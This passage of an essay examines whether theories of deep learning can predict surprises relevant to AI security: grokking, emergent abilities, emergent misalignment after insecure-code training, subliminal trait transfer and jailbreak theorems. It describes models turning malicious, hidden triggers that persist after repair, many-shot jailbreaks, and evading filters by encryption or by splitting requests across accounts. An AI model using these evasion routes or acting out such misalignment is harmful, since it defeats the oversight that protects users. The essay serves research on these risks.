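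One frequency *k* isn't enough, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the cosines. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the answer that is one too high scores about −2. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the error much worse, but deleting everything except those five reduced the error by 70%.

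Early in training, this network works much like Worden's imagined multiplier, which looks up every product in a table. By the end, it follows a procedure that works for every pair of numbers, and there is a short explanation of why it works. Worden thinks such an explanation is impossible for large networks. Nobody needs the explanation to trust this network, because anyone can try all 12,769 sums. A language model can receive more possible messages than anyone could ever try, so an explanation would be much more useful, but it is also much harder to get.

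Nanda and colleagues also used this account to trace what had happened before the jump. They went back to earlier versions of the network and measured how well each did using only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it built the general method, while its error on new sums stayed flat. After that, weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers, and the error on new sums fell suddenly. Someone testing the network on new sums at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it couldn't add, although it had already built most of the general method.

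This result is a problem for inability arguments, because a developer could measure a capability as absent shortly before further training makes it appear. The two internal measures would have given a warning, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after studying the finished network and learning which frequencies to look for. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come.

Later explanations did predict new behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes work by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. The general circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, while the general circuit does not, so memorising should win when there are few enough examples. Varma and colleagues predicted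 that a network that had already grokked would stop generalising if they continued training it on too few examples ("ungrokking"), and that a network trained on close to the threshold number of examples would generalise late and only partly ("semi-grokking"). They then observed both.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave a related explanation of grokking, based on the overall size of the weights. They used it to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from networks trained on arithmetic. That they could do both is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right.

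But these networks are small, and the explanations of them still have gaps. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) points out that networks can learn clock arithmetic by either of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and that it is much less clear how training produces these methods than how they work. Researchers who work out how one network does this arithmetic therefore can't assume that another does it the same way.

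### Jumps that depend on the scoring

Grokking is a jump in performance during the training of one network, but researchers also noticed jumps between models of different sizes. Small models would all fail at some task, such as adding four-digit numbers, and a larger one would do it fairly well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. Scaling laws, which forecast only average error, hadn't predicted them either.

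Such jumps would undermine the trend that METR relied on when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers the reassuring explanation that the scoring creates the jumps. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

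| Chance of getting each token right | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the model improves from 8 correct tokens out of 10 to 9.5, but its all-or-nothing score rises from 11% to 60%. In the bottom row of the table, the model gets half its tokens right, but it would more likely than not get every question wrong on a 500-question test, and so would seem to have no ability.

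Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them on models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they still scored whole answers but asked many more questions, every model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate the formula implies. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

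Mistakes on different tokens aren't really independent, but the approximation that they are fits the data well. The explanation combines scaling laws with a bit of arithmetic about the test, and requires no knowledge of a network's internals.

Smooth improvement in per-token accuracy is less reassuring for security than it sounds. An attacker whose ten-step exploit has nine correct steps usually has nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and by that measure the danger does rise quickly. The smooth measure helps a developer predict the rise, but small errors in forecast accuracy become large errors in the expected success rate. On a ten-token task, a developer who expects 90% accuracy per token and gets 95% has planned for a success rate of 35% and faces one of 60%.

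According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, some jumps in ability disappear under smoother scoring and others don't. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results sometimes form two clusters, because some of the models learn the task and others never do. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

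*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a cleaner counterexample, a retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The threshold is real but predictable, since anyone who knows the required number of layers can tell which models will fail. Nobody has worked out such a number for writing an exploit or planning an attack.

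Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses grokking alongside these jumps. In Nanda and colleagues' network, even a smooth measure of the error on new sums stayed flat for thousands of passes and then dropped. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who were writing about the size of models, not the length of training. But it shows that a finer score for a model's outputs won't always reveal progress inside the model.

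### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

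Betley and colleagues also trained the model on secure code in the same way, and it didn't become malicious. In another control, they kept the flawed code but changed the requests to give it an educational purpose. Most of the effect disappeared, which suggested that it depended on the apparent intent behind the code. This second result has not replicated as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an earlier study of open models still found some misalignment with the educational version, and that its own ratings didn't distinguish the two versions at all.

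In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the main experiment and looked for the cause. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and other copies on correct advice about the same subjects. Only the wrong advice made the model malicious. For instance, after training on bad car advice, a model asked for ways to make money quickly suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in models that learned only from a score that rewarded wrong answers.

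Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the activity before and after the harmful training. They examined the thousand features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most, and narrowed these down to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful one, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and reducing it in the misaligned copies made their answers less malicious.

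Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Bad code is easier to produce in the role of a bad character, so training on it strengthens that role and the villain's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this account independently in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they could also return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to those features, they found stories about villains and domination.

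The explanation suggested that activity in the toxic persona feature could serve as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues trained models on different proportions of correct and incorrect examples. When only 5% of the examples were incorrect, the feature was noticeably more active, but the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Malicious answers appeared only when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

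This is the most promising result here for people who want to look inside models, but it is still far from a dependable warning sign. In Kaur's terms, we need to know how often a warning sign appears in models that will misbehave and how often it appears in models that won't. Wang and colleagues' feature separated the two groups perfectly, but they tested it largely on the kinds of models they had used to find it. They also say their case was fairly easy, because they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, it was common, and the training that caused it was short.

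They also proposed a remedy. Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code cut the rate of malicious answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such a repair can hide part of the problem without removing it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, GPT-4o passed the usual tests but still gave an occasional malicious answer when the prompt resembled the insecure code it was first trained on. Srivastava's theorems describe this kind of trigger, and here it came from ordinary training.

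Replications in 2026 have made the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each one twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two became more misaligned from the insecure code both times, and these were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Three others did so once. With only two runs per model, some of these weaker cases may be real.

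*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a drop in alignment in all four models it tested, and the two with published sizes were also very large. But size can't be the only factor, because Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after different harmful training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways.

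Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learn to write insecure code well before they become malicious. In five of seven cases, they could have stopped training at a point where the model had at least 90% of the skill and no measurable misalignment. They conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long. This is useful to a developer who already knows about emergent misalignment and tests for it at every stage, but it wouldn't have helped anyone discover the effect.

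The persona account doesn't predict which models will be affected or how badly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a forecast. It found signs that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the harmful training can partly predict its scores on them afterwards.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In the fourth case, the training data looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Malicious tendencies could pass on in the same way.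 Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it mostly when teacher and student had started as the same model.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain it. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs on the inputs differ. The argument doesn't depend on what the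 inputs are about, so they could be numbers even if Δ gave the teacher a love of owls.

The theorem explains why filtering the data for meaning doesn't help, but it covers less than the experiments. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to the first step near the shared starting point, while actual training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found that the student moved weakly towards the teacher throughout. The owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and only a different instruction, so Δ was strictly zero in that experiment, and the theorem is suggestive but doesn't apply as it stands.

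Later papers have replicated the effect, but they also found that it depends on conditions the theorem doesn't mention. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with somewhat different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full retraining in three models.

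The student's system prompt mattered just as much. One of Nief and colleagues' students, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). Without it, the figure was 13%, close to the 9% for a model without this training, so an evaluator who left out the prompt would have found almost no effect. Most of the effect came from what the additional weights did at the word "Qwen".

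The requirement that teacher and student start from the same model has also weakened. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it should hold because the student can recover the teacher's bias from the odd patterns in the numbers only if the two networks have the same internal structure, which unrelated networks don't.

But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer in every combination it tried, including models with different starting weights, different training text and different sizes. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a model from another family named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on numbers generated by a cat-loving Qwen model, while a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. The theorem isn't wrong, since it shows only that a shared start is sufficient for transfer, not that it is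 necessary. But a developer who relied on it to rule out transfer between different models would have been mistaken.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher. They took lists of truly random numbers, estimated how much learning each number would push the model towards or away from a chosen animal, such as the elephant, and left the unhelpful numbers out of the training. Their estimate is first-order, like the reasoning behind the theorem, and it worked well enough to steer the model. They call the result preliminary and say they are unsure why it works.

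### What the explanations were good for

In all four cases, experiment came first. Burda and Edwards had no hypothesis about long training, and nobody had predicted from the theory of networks that training a model on flawed code would lead it to produce threats. Anyone who had waited for a theory before experimenting would have missed all four findings, so LeCun's comparison with the telescope is fair.

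The explanations still showed researchers what to look for, which further experiments of the same kind would have done slowly or not at all. Researchers would have little reason to check whether a network can unlearn arithmetic by training on too few sums unless they already thought that two circuits were competing. The persona account gave Wang and colleagues something to measure while their behavioural test still read zero. A developer could not tell that lists of numbers were dangerous by reading them. According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine where a model and its training data came from, advice that makes sense only to someone who accepts that harmless-looking data can carry a trait.

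The explanations become weaker as the networks become larger. The explanation for clock arithmetic is a complete method, checked piece by piece. For GPT-4o, researchers have identified ten relevant features out of 2.1 million, and Wang and colleagues say that their understanding of how these produce behaviour is limited. Experimenters also keep finding conditions that the explanations left out, such as the word "Qwen" or the size of the model. A developer can use this work to test for four known surprises, and perhaps to choose better places to look for a fifth, but it doesn't support a claim that there isn't a fifth.

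### Does a failure confirm the theory that predicted failure?

Showing that training can go wrong doesn't test people's reasons for expecting it to. Some theorists have long argued that a capable system with almost any goal will try to gain power and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. When a model learns to write flawed code and then talks about ruling the world, this is hardly evidence for the theorists' argument if Wang and colleagues are right that the model is playing a villain from its training text. The model would talk this way whether or not the argument is sound.

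This objection matters to anyone who has to repair the system or predict its next failure, but not to someone who only wants to refute a security claim, because any reproducible failure does that. If the failure comes from imitation, cleaner training data and monitoring the persona features might be enough to prevent it. If it comes from the competent pursuit of goals, it should get worse as models become better at planning, and a detector for villain personas could miss it.

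To tell these explanations apart, researchers need an account of how a model makes decisions that is precise enough to predict what it will do in situations it hasn't faced. For example, they could test a model in a situation where being switched off would help it achieve its goal. A model that resists shutdown because it would normally prevent the model from achieving its goal should then stop resisting, while one that is playing a villain might well continue.

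## What theories of training and of tasks predict in advance

In those four cases, most of the work of explaining the behaviour began after someone had found it by accident. A developer who wants to call a model secure needs to predict failures before they happen, so it is fair to test the proposed theories on whether they can do this. Some of them describe how training shapes a network, others start from the task the network learned, and a few are theorems about what an attacker will always be able to do.

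### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the mechanics that physicists use for moving bodies, fluids and gases. They are optimistic mainly because developers write a network's update rule themselves and can record every weight at every step, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation. A theory is still difficult to develop because so many weights affect one another in ways that depend on complicated data.

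Their evidence comes from five lines of research. One is the study of networks simple enough to solve exactly. If the neurons only scale and add their inputs, a theorist can calculate the whole course of training under some assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Such a network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest. Realistic networks also often learn simple things before complex ones.

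Another line of theory studies infinitely wide networks. It shows that a very wide network can train in two ways. In "lazy" training, the weights hardly move and the network's internal features stay as they were at the start, while in "rich" training the features change to suit the data. Which happens depends on how the developer scales the network's output at the start, and experiments on networks of ordinary size show the same split.

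Researchers have also found simple laws by measurement, including the scaling laws. A less familiar one concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose the error forms a valley with curvature *h*, and a weight is a distance *w* from the bottom. The slope is *hw*, so one step takes the weight from *w* to (1 − η*h*)*w*. If *h* is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training should diverge. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Theorists can now explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

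In the fourth line of research, researchers try to separate the effects of the settings that developers choose, such as learning rate and network width. In the last, they collect examples of behaviour that very different networks share. For example, two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that a simple explanation might cover both.

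### Tuning a large network on a small one

The work on settings has had the clearest practical success. Suppose a developer finds that a learning rate of 0.01 works best for a test network with 256 neurons in each layer, and now wants to train a network with 8,192 neurons in each layer, which is 32 times as wide. Each neuron adds up signals from all the neurons in the previous layer. The usual training algorithms for language models change every weight by roughly the same amount at each step, and these changes tend to reinforce one another. The old learning rate would therefore change each neuron's total about 32 times as much in the wider network, so the developer has to divide the rate for those layers by about 32 to get the same effect.

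Theorists worked out corrections of this kind for the whole network by asking which ones keep training stable at infinite width while still letting the features change. With these corrections, the best learning rate should stay about the same at every width. In an experiment with small language models that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best rate fell as the models got wider under the standard scheme but hardly moved under the corrected one. Developers can use this to tune a small model and apply the same settings to a large one. However, the theory holds strictly only at infinite width, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

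Theory has had less success with scaling laws. If a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. A developer who has measured that exponent on small models can forecast the error of a large one, but nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent from the data and the network's design. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response from a researcher in the field, argues that predicting the exponent correctly would be a good sign that a theory uses the right concepts, because this single number depends on the data, the network and the training algorithm.

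### Averages and attackers

Simon and colleagues state that this research favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That choice is sensible for explaining why training works, but it is a serious limitation for a security claim, because an attacker looks for the worst case.

Suppose a model's error is usually around 2 per token, but a flaw adds 20 to it on one token in a billion. The average error rises by 0.00000002, which is too small for us to detect with any scaling law, so we could not use the theory to tell a model with the flaw from one without it.

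A theory could instead predict an average over *attacks*. Jones and colleagues come close to this when they forecast the worst prompt in a large batch. But such a theory has to describe how attackers choose what to try, and attackers can change their methods after reading it. Learning mechanics doesn't cover attackers' choices. Simon and colleagues also expect it to break down in small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They mean unusual networks, but jailbreaks are also handcrafted special cases.

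Their own argument about safety is more indirect. They say that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate, and that their theory could give interpretability researchers firmer definitions, for instance of a "feature". Both claims seem plausible, and neither requires a worst-case bound.

Some doubt the project because people have looked for a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks began to work well only recently, that there is now far more to measure, and that other sciences took decades too. They admit that the networks theorists understand are primitive next to a language model, but think that partial theories can still help, as the learning-rate result does. Some sceptics say that we need a theory of data instead, while Simon and colleagues want both. *thoughts on learning mechanics* is less hopeful about a theory of data because its author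 has not yet come across a satisfying one.

Another objection is that a theory of weights is too fine-grained to show a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study a network at the level of physics, biology or psychology. They place learning mechanics at the level of physics, and expect mechanistic interpretability, at the level of biology, to connect it to psychology. This is a good defence of the science, but whether an email assistant obeys a hidden instruction is a question about its psychology, which by their account is two levels above learning mechanics.

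### Same answers, different methods

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that theory is needed because of a problem closer to security. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and then give different answers on inputs outside that data. The paper concludes that standard testing can't assure the safety of widely deployed, general-purpose systems.

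Suppose a network is given one point on a line through the origin and must output the line's height at *x* = 5. Every line in training is either *y* = 2*x* or *y* = 3*x*. One network learns to divide *y* by *x* to get the slope, while another memorises the two slopes and picks whichever fits the point better. Both are correct on every training line, so no score on those lines can distinguish them. For example, both output 10 for the point (1, 2). But for (1, 2.4), which is on neither training line, the first network outputs 12 and the second outputs 10.

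The same could happen to the email assistant. One version might learn to ignore any instruction that doesn't come from its user, and another to ignore emails with phrases like "disregard your previous instructions". If every hidden instruction in training used such a phrase, both would look equally safe, but an attacker could fool the second version with a politely worded request. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* similarly observes that two image classifiers with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how they handle unfamiliar pictures and adversarial examples.

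The argument holds for scores on the training data, but tests can still separate the two networks. A single point with a slope of 2.4 is enough, if the tester thinks to try it. Random samples can also bound the leak rate on ordinary mail, whichever rule the assistant has learned. The conclusion that testing can't suffice is therefore too broad for claims about familiar conditions. It is much stronger for new conditions and for attackers, because the tester then has to guess which of many possible rules the network learned.

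### Predicting which method a network learns

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to replace that guess with a prediction from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights can make a network behave identically. If a neuron always outputs zero, for example, changing the weights that carry its signal onward doesn't affect the network's output. A solution that leaves many weights free in this way takes up more of the space of possible settings, so training is more likely to find it.

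The theory measures this room with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. Among the settings near a solution, the share with an error within a small amount ε of the best is proportional to ε^λ, leaving out a minor correction. With a single weight *w* and an error of *w*², λ is 1/2, and the error stays within 0.0001 for *w* between −0.01 and 0.01. With an error of *w*⁴, λ is 1/4, and the range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1. A lower λ means a simpler solution.

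Watanabe's results describe an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings by Bayes' rule. After *n* examples, the learner gives more weight to the solution with the lower value of *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster, so the more accurate solution eventually gets more weight, but a simpler, less accurate one can have more until then. If the simpler solution's error is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 10, it has more weight until *n*/ln *n* reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples.

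Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude from this that a developer could write training data that specify the intended behaviour perfectly and still get a simpler substitute, because the network had not seen enough data to favour the intended behaviour. In a related experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained networks on a harder version of the line problem. The networks first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moved to the memorised one, as the theory would suggest.

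In that experiment, though, further training led the network away from the simple solution, which was the one most people would want. In Nanda and colleagues' clock arithmetic experiment, the network memorised first and learned the general method later. So researchers can't use the theory as a rule of thumb for whether more training makes a network safer. They have to find the particular solutions they care about and then estimate λ for each.

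Real training also isn't Bayesian, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not end at the most probable settings. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes the Bayesian learner as a model whose predictions researchers must check on real networks. By the time of that talk, Hoogland's group had checked predictions on toy networks and small language models and was moving on to larger networks, including one trained on photographs, though these were still much smaller than the models that companies sell.

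For security, it matters even more how far the theory applies beyond the training data. Hoogland says that, under some conditions, the theory predicts how well the idealised learner does on new data of the same kind. For slightly different data, the group calculates a first-order correction, such as the effect of giving one source of text a little more weight. For very different data, Hoogland hopes that a few further corrections will be enough, but an email written to deceive the assistant may be too different for that.

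### What the boiler inquiry recommended

Hoogland's case for theory rests partly on history. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated and recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. According to Hoogland, it also asked for research into the underlying laws, and thermodynamics followed over the next few decades. Hoogland compares the valves to the guardrails companies now put around models, and the pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities, but the equivalent of thermodynamics is missing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues extend the comparison to nuclear power stations, which they say nobody could run safely without nuclear physics.

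LeCun used the steam engine to argue that engineers need not wait for theory. The boiler inquiry partly supports him, because its practical advice came decades before thermodynamics. But the committee already knew the most important fact, that boilers burst when the pressure gets too high. A safety valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused it, and an engineer can check the valve without understanding heat. Nobody knows what quantity to measure in a language model to tell that it is about to do something harmful, or whether there is just one.

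The theorist Misha Belkin asks for quantities of this kind in *The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk*, an essay that Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023) quotes with approval. Belkin uses "theory" to mean identifying precise measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do, more than proving rigorous theorems. Belkin calls such a theory a prerequisite for managing the risks of AI, and adds that without one it is difficult to see how anyone could control these systems or counter them "in adversarial situations".

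No observation could refute this as a claim about what is necessary, which is the weakness Herley identified. It is more useful as a description of what to look for. A single quantity could support a safeguard long before anyone had a complete theory, if it rose before the harm occurred and an attacker couldn't keep it low.

### Predictions from the task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made testable predictions about language models without looking inside them. They reasoned from what the models are trained to do, much as biologists reason from what an animal must do to survive. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, so they should have good spatial memory, and they do remember places better than related jays that depend less on buried food. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word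 of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that they would do better when the task was common online, when the right answer was probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input was probable text. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Accuracy in the favourable case | Accuracy in the unfavourable case |
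|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (answer is probable text) | 13% (answer is improbable text) |
| Reverse the order of some words | 97% (answer is probable text) | 53% (answer is improbable text) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | 21% (input is probable text) | 11% (input is improbable text) |

When the cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, by far the most common version online, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning. For the same sentence with a shift of 12 places, it produced a fluent but incorrect sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

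Suppose the model's rough working favours the right answer over a near miss by 100 to 1, but the near miss is 1,000 times as common in text. A system that combines the two will prefer the near miss by 10 to 1. A person who decodes letter by letter does not need to consider how common the answer is.

These figures are out of date. In 2024 McCoy and several of the same colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the answer was probable text. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect and was never presented as a way to predict its size. It also covered only next-word prediction, not the later training that has become a much larger part of how companies make models. A current model that can run code could decode either cipher with a few lines of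 Python.

The theory is useful for security because it helps predict where a model's refusals may have gaps. Developers write most of their examples of refusals in ordinary language, so we might expect gaps in codes and other rare kinds of text. Attackers can use the same reasoning, and Cunningham and colleagues had to redesign Anthropic's filters partly because attackers had obtained encoded answers.

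In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used a theory of the task to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They start from the premise that producing a correct statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only know them if it has seen them. If many birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen most species only once has probably missed many more. From this they derive a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear just once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

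This assumes that the model always answers and that its probabilities roughly match how often it is right. A model could avoid the errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues say ordinary test scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing can't lower the score. If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

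The birthday limit comes from counting facts in the data, so people can use it without understanding the network. It is also an average over a class of questions, but testers and attackers can use it to choose which class to try.

### Theorems that predict insecurity

Some theorists have tried to prove that whole kinds of defence must fail. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a bad behaviour has become much less likely but hasn't been removed completely, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more and more likely.

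One theory treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with the bad writer having a very small share. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which of the two is writing. Suppose the bad writer starts with a share of one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are ten times as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one. Each sentence multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after six sentences and 100 to 1 in favour of the bad writer after eight. If further safety training cut the starting share to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

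The result depends on the model being a mixture of a good writer and a bad one. The bad writer has to stay bad as the text goes on, and its sentences have to stay distinguishable from the good writer's. The tiny probability that every model gives to every possible text isn't enough on its own. The prompt also has to be long enough, so limiting its length is a real defence. The theorem doesn't prove that any actual model is such a mixture, although Wang and colleagues' later discovery of a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o makes this more believable.

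The theorem predicted that longer prompts should make jailbreaks more likely to succeed, though people were already jailbreaking chatbots in 2023. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They filled prompts with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, and the models complied more often as the number of exchanges grew. Other explanations fit this result too, since models are generally good at continuing a pattern.

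*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that try to block text because of its meaning. One of its arguments extends Turing's proof about halting to other program behaviour, and implies that no filter can separate harmful code from harmless code without error. The argument assumes that there is no limit on the programs the filter must judge, and that it may not block harmless ones. It therefore doesn't rule out a filter that rejects everything it can't verify, but such a filter would refuse a lot of useful code.

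Another argument, which doesn't rely on undecidable problems, is that a filter can't judge an answer if the model follows instructions to encode it in a way the filter can't decode. A filter that reads the whole conversation will often find those instructions and could use them to decode the answer. But a user could send a public encryption key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the user can read. If the model could encrypt its answer with that key, no filter that sees only the text could decode it. GPT-4's poor results with ciphers in 2023 therefore gave some protection, and the argument gets stronger as models get better at them.

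Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and combine the answers. This works if each piece is acceptable by itself and the filter can't connect them, for example because the user spreads them over several accounts. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control who can get what, instead of expecting a better filter to solve it.

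These theorems can refute a claim that a defence stops every attack, but they are of little use in judging a claim that a defence makes attacks slow or expensive. Anthropic made the second kind of claim for its classifiers. What the theorems show about a given case depends largely on whether their assumptions fit it, as with Srivastava's theorems on hidden triggers and the theorem about subliminal learning.

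### If theory didn't build these models

A common objection is that theory has rarely driven progress in machine learning. Simon and colleagues largely accept this history, writing that people still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. If mathematics did so little to make models capable, it may seem odd to expect it to make them secure.

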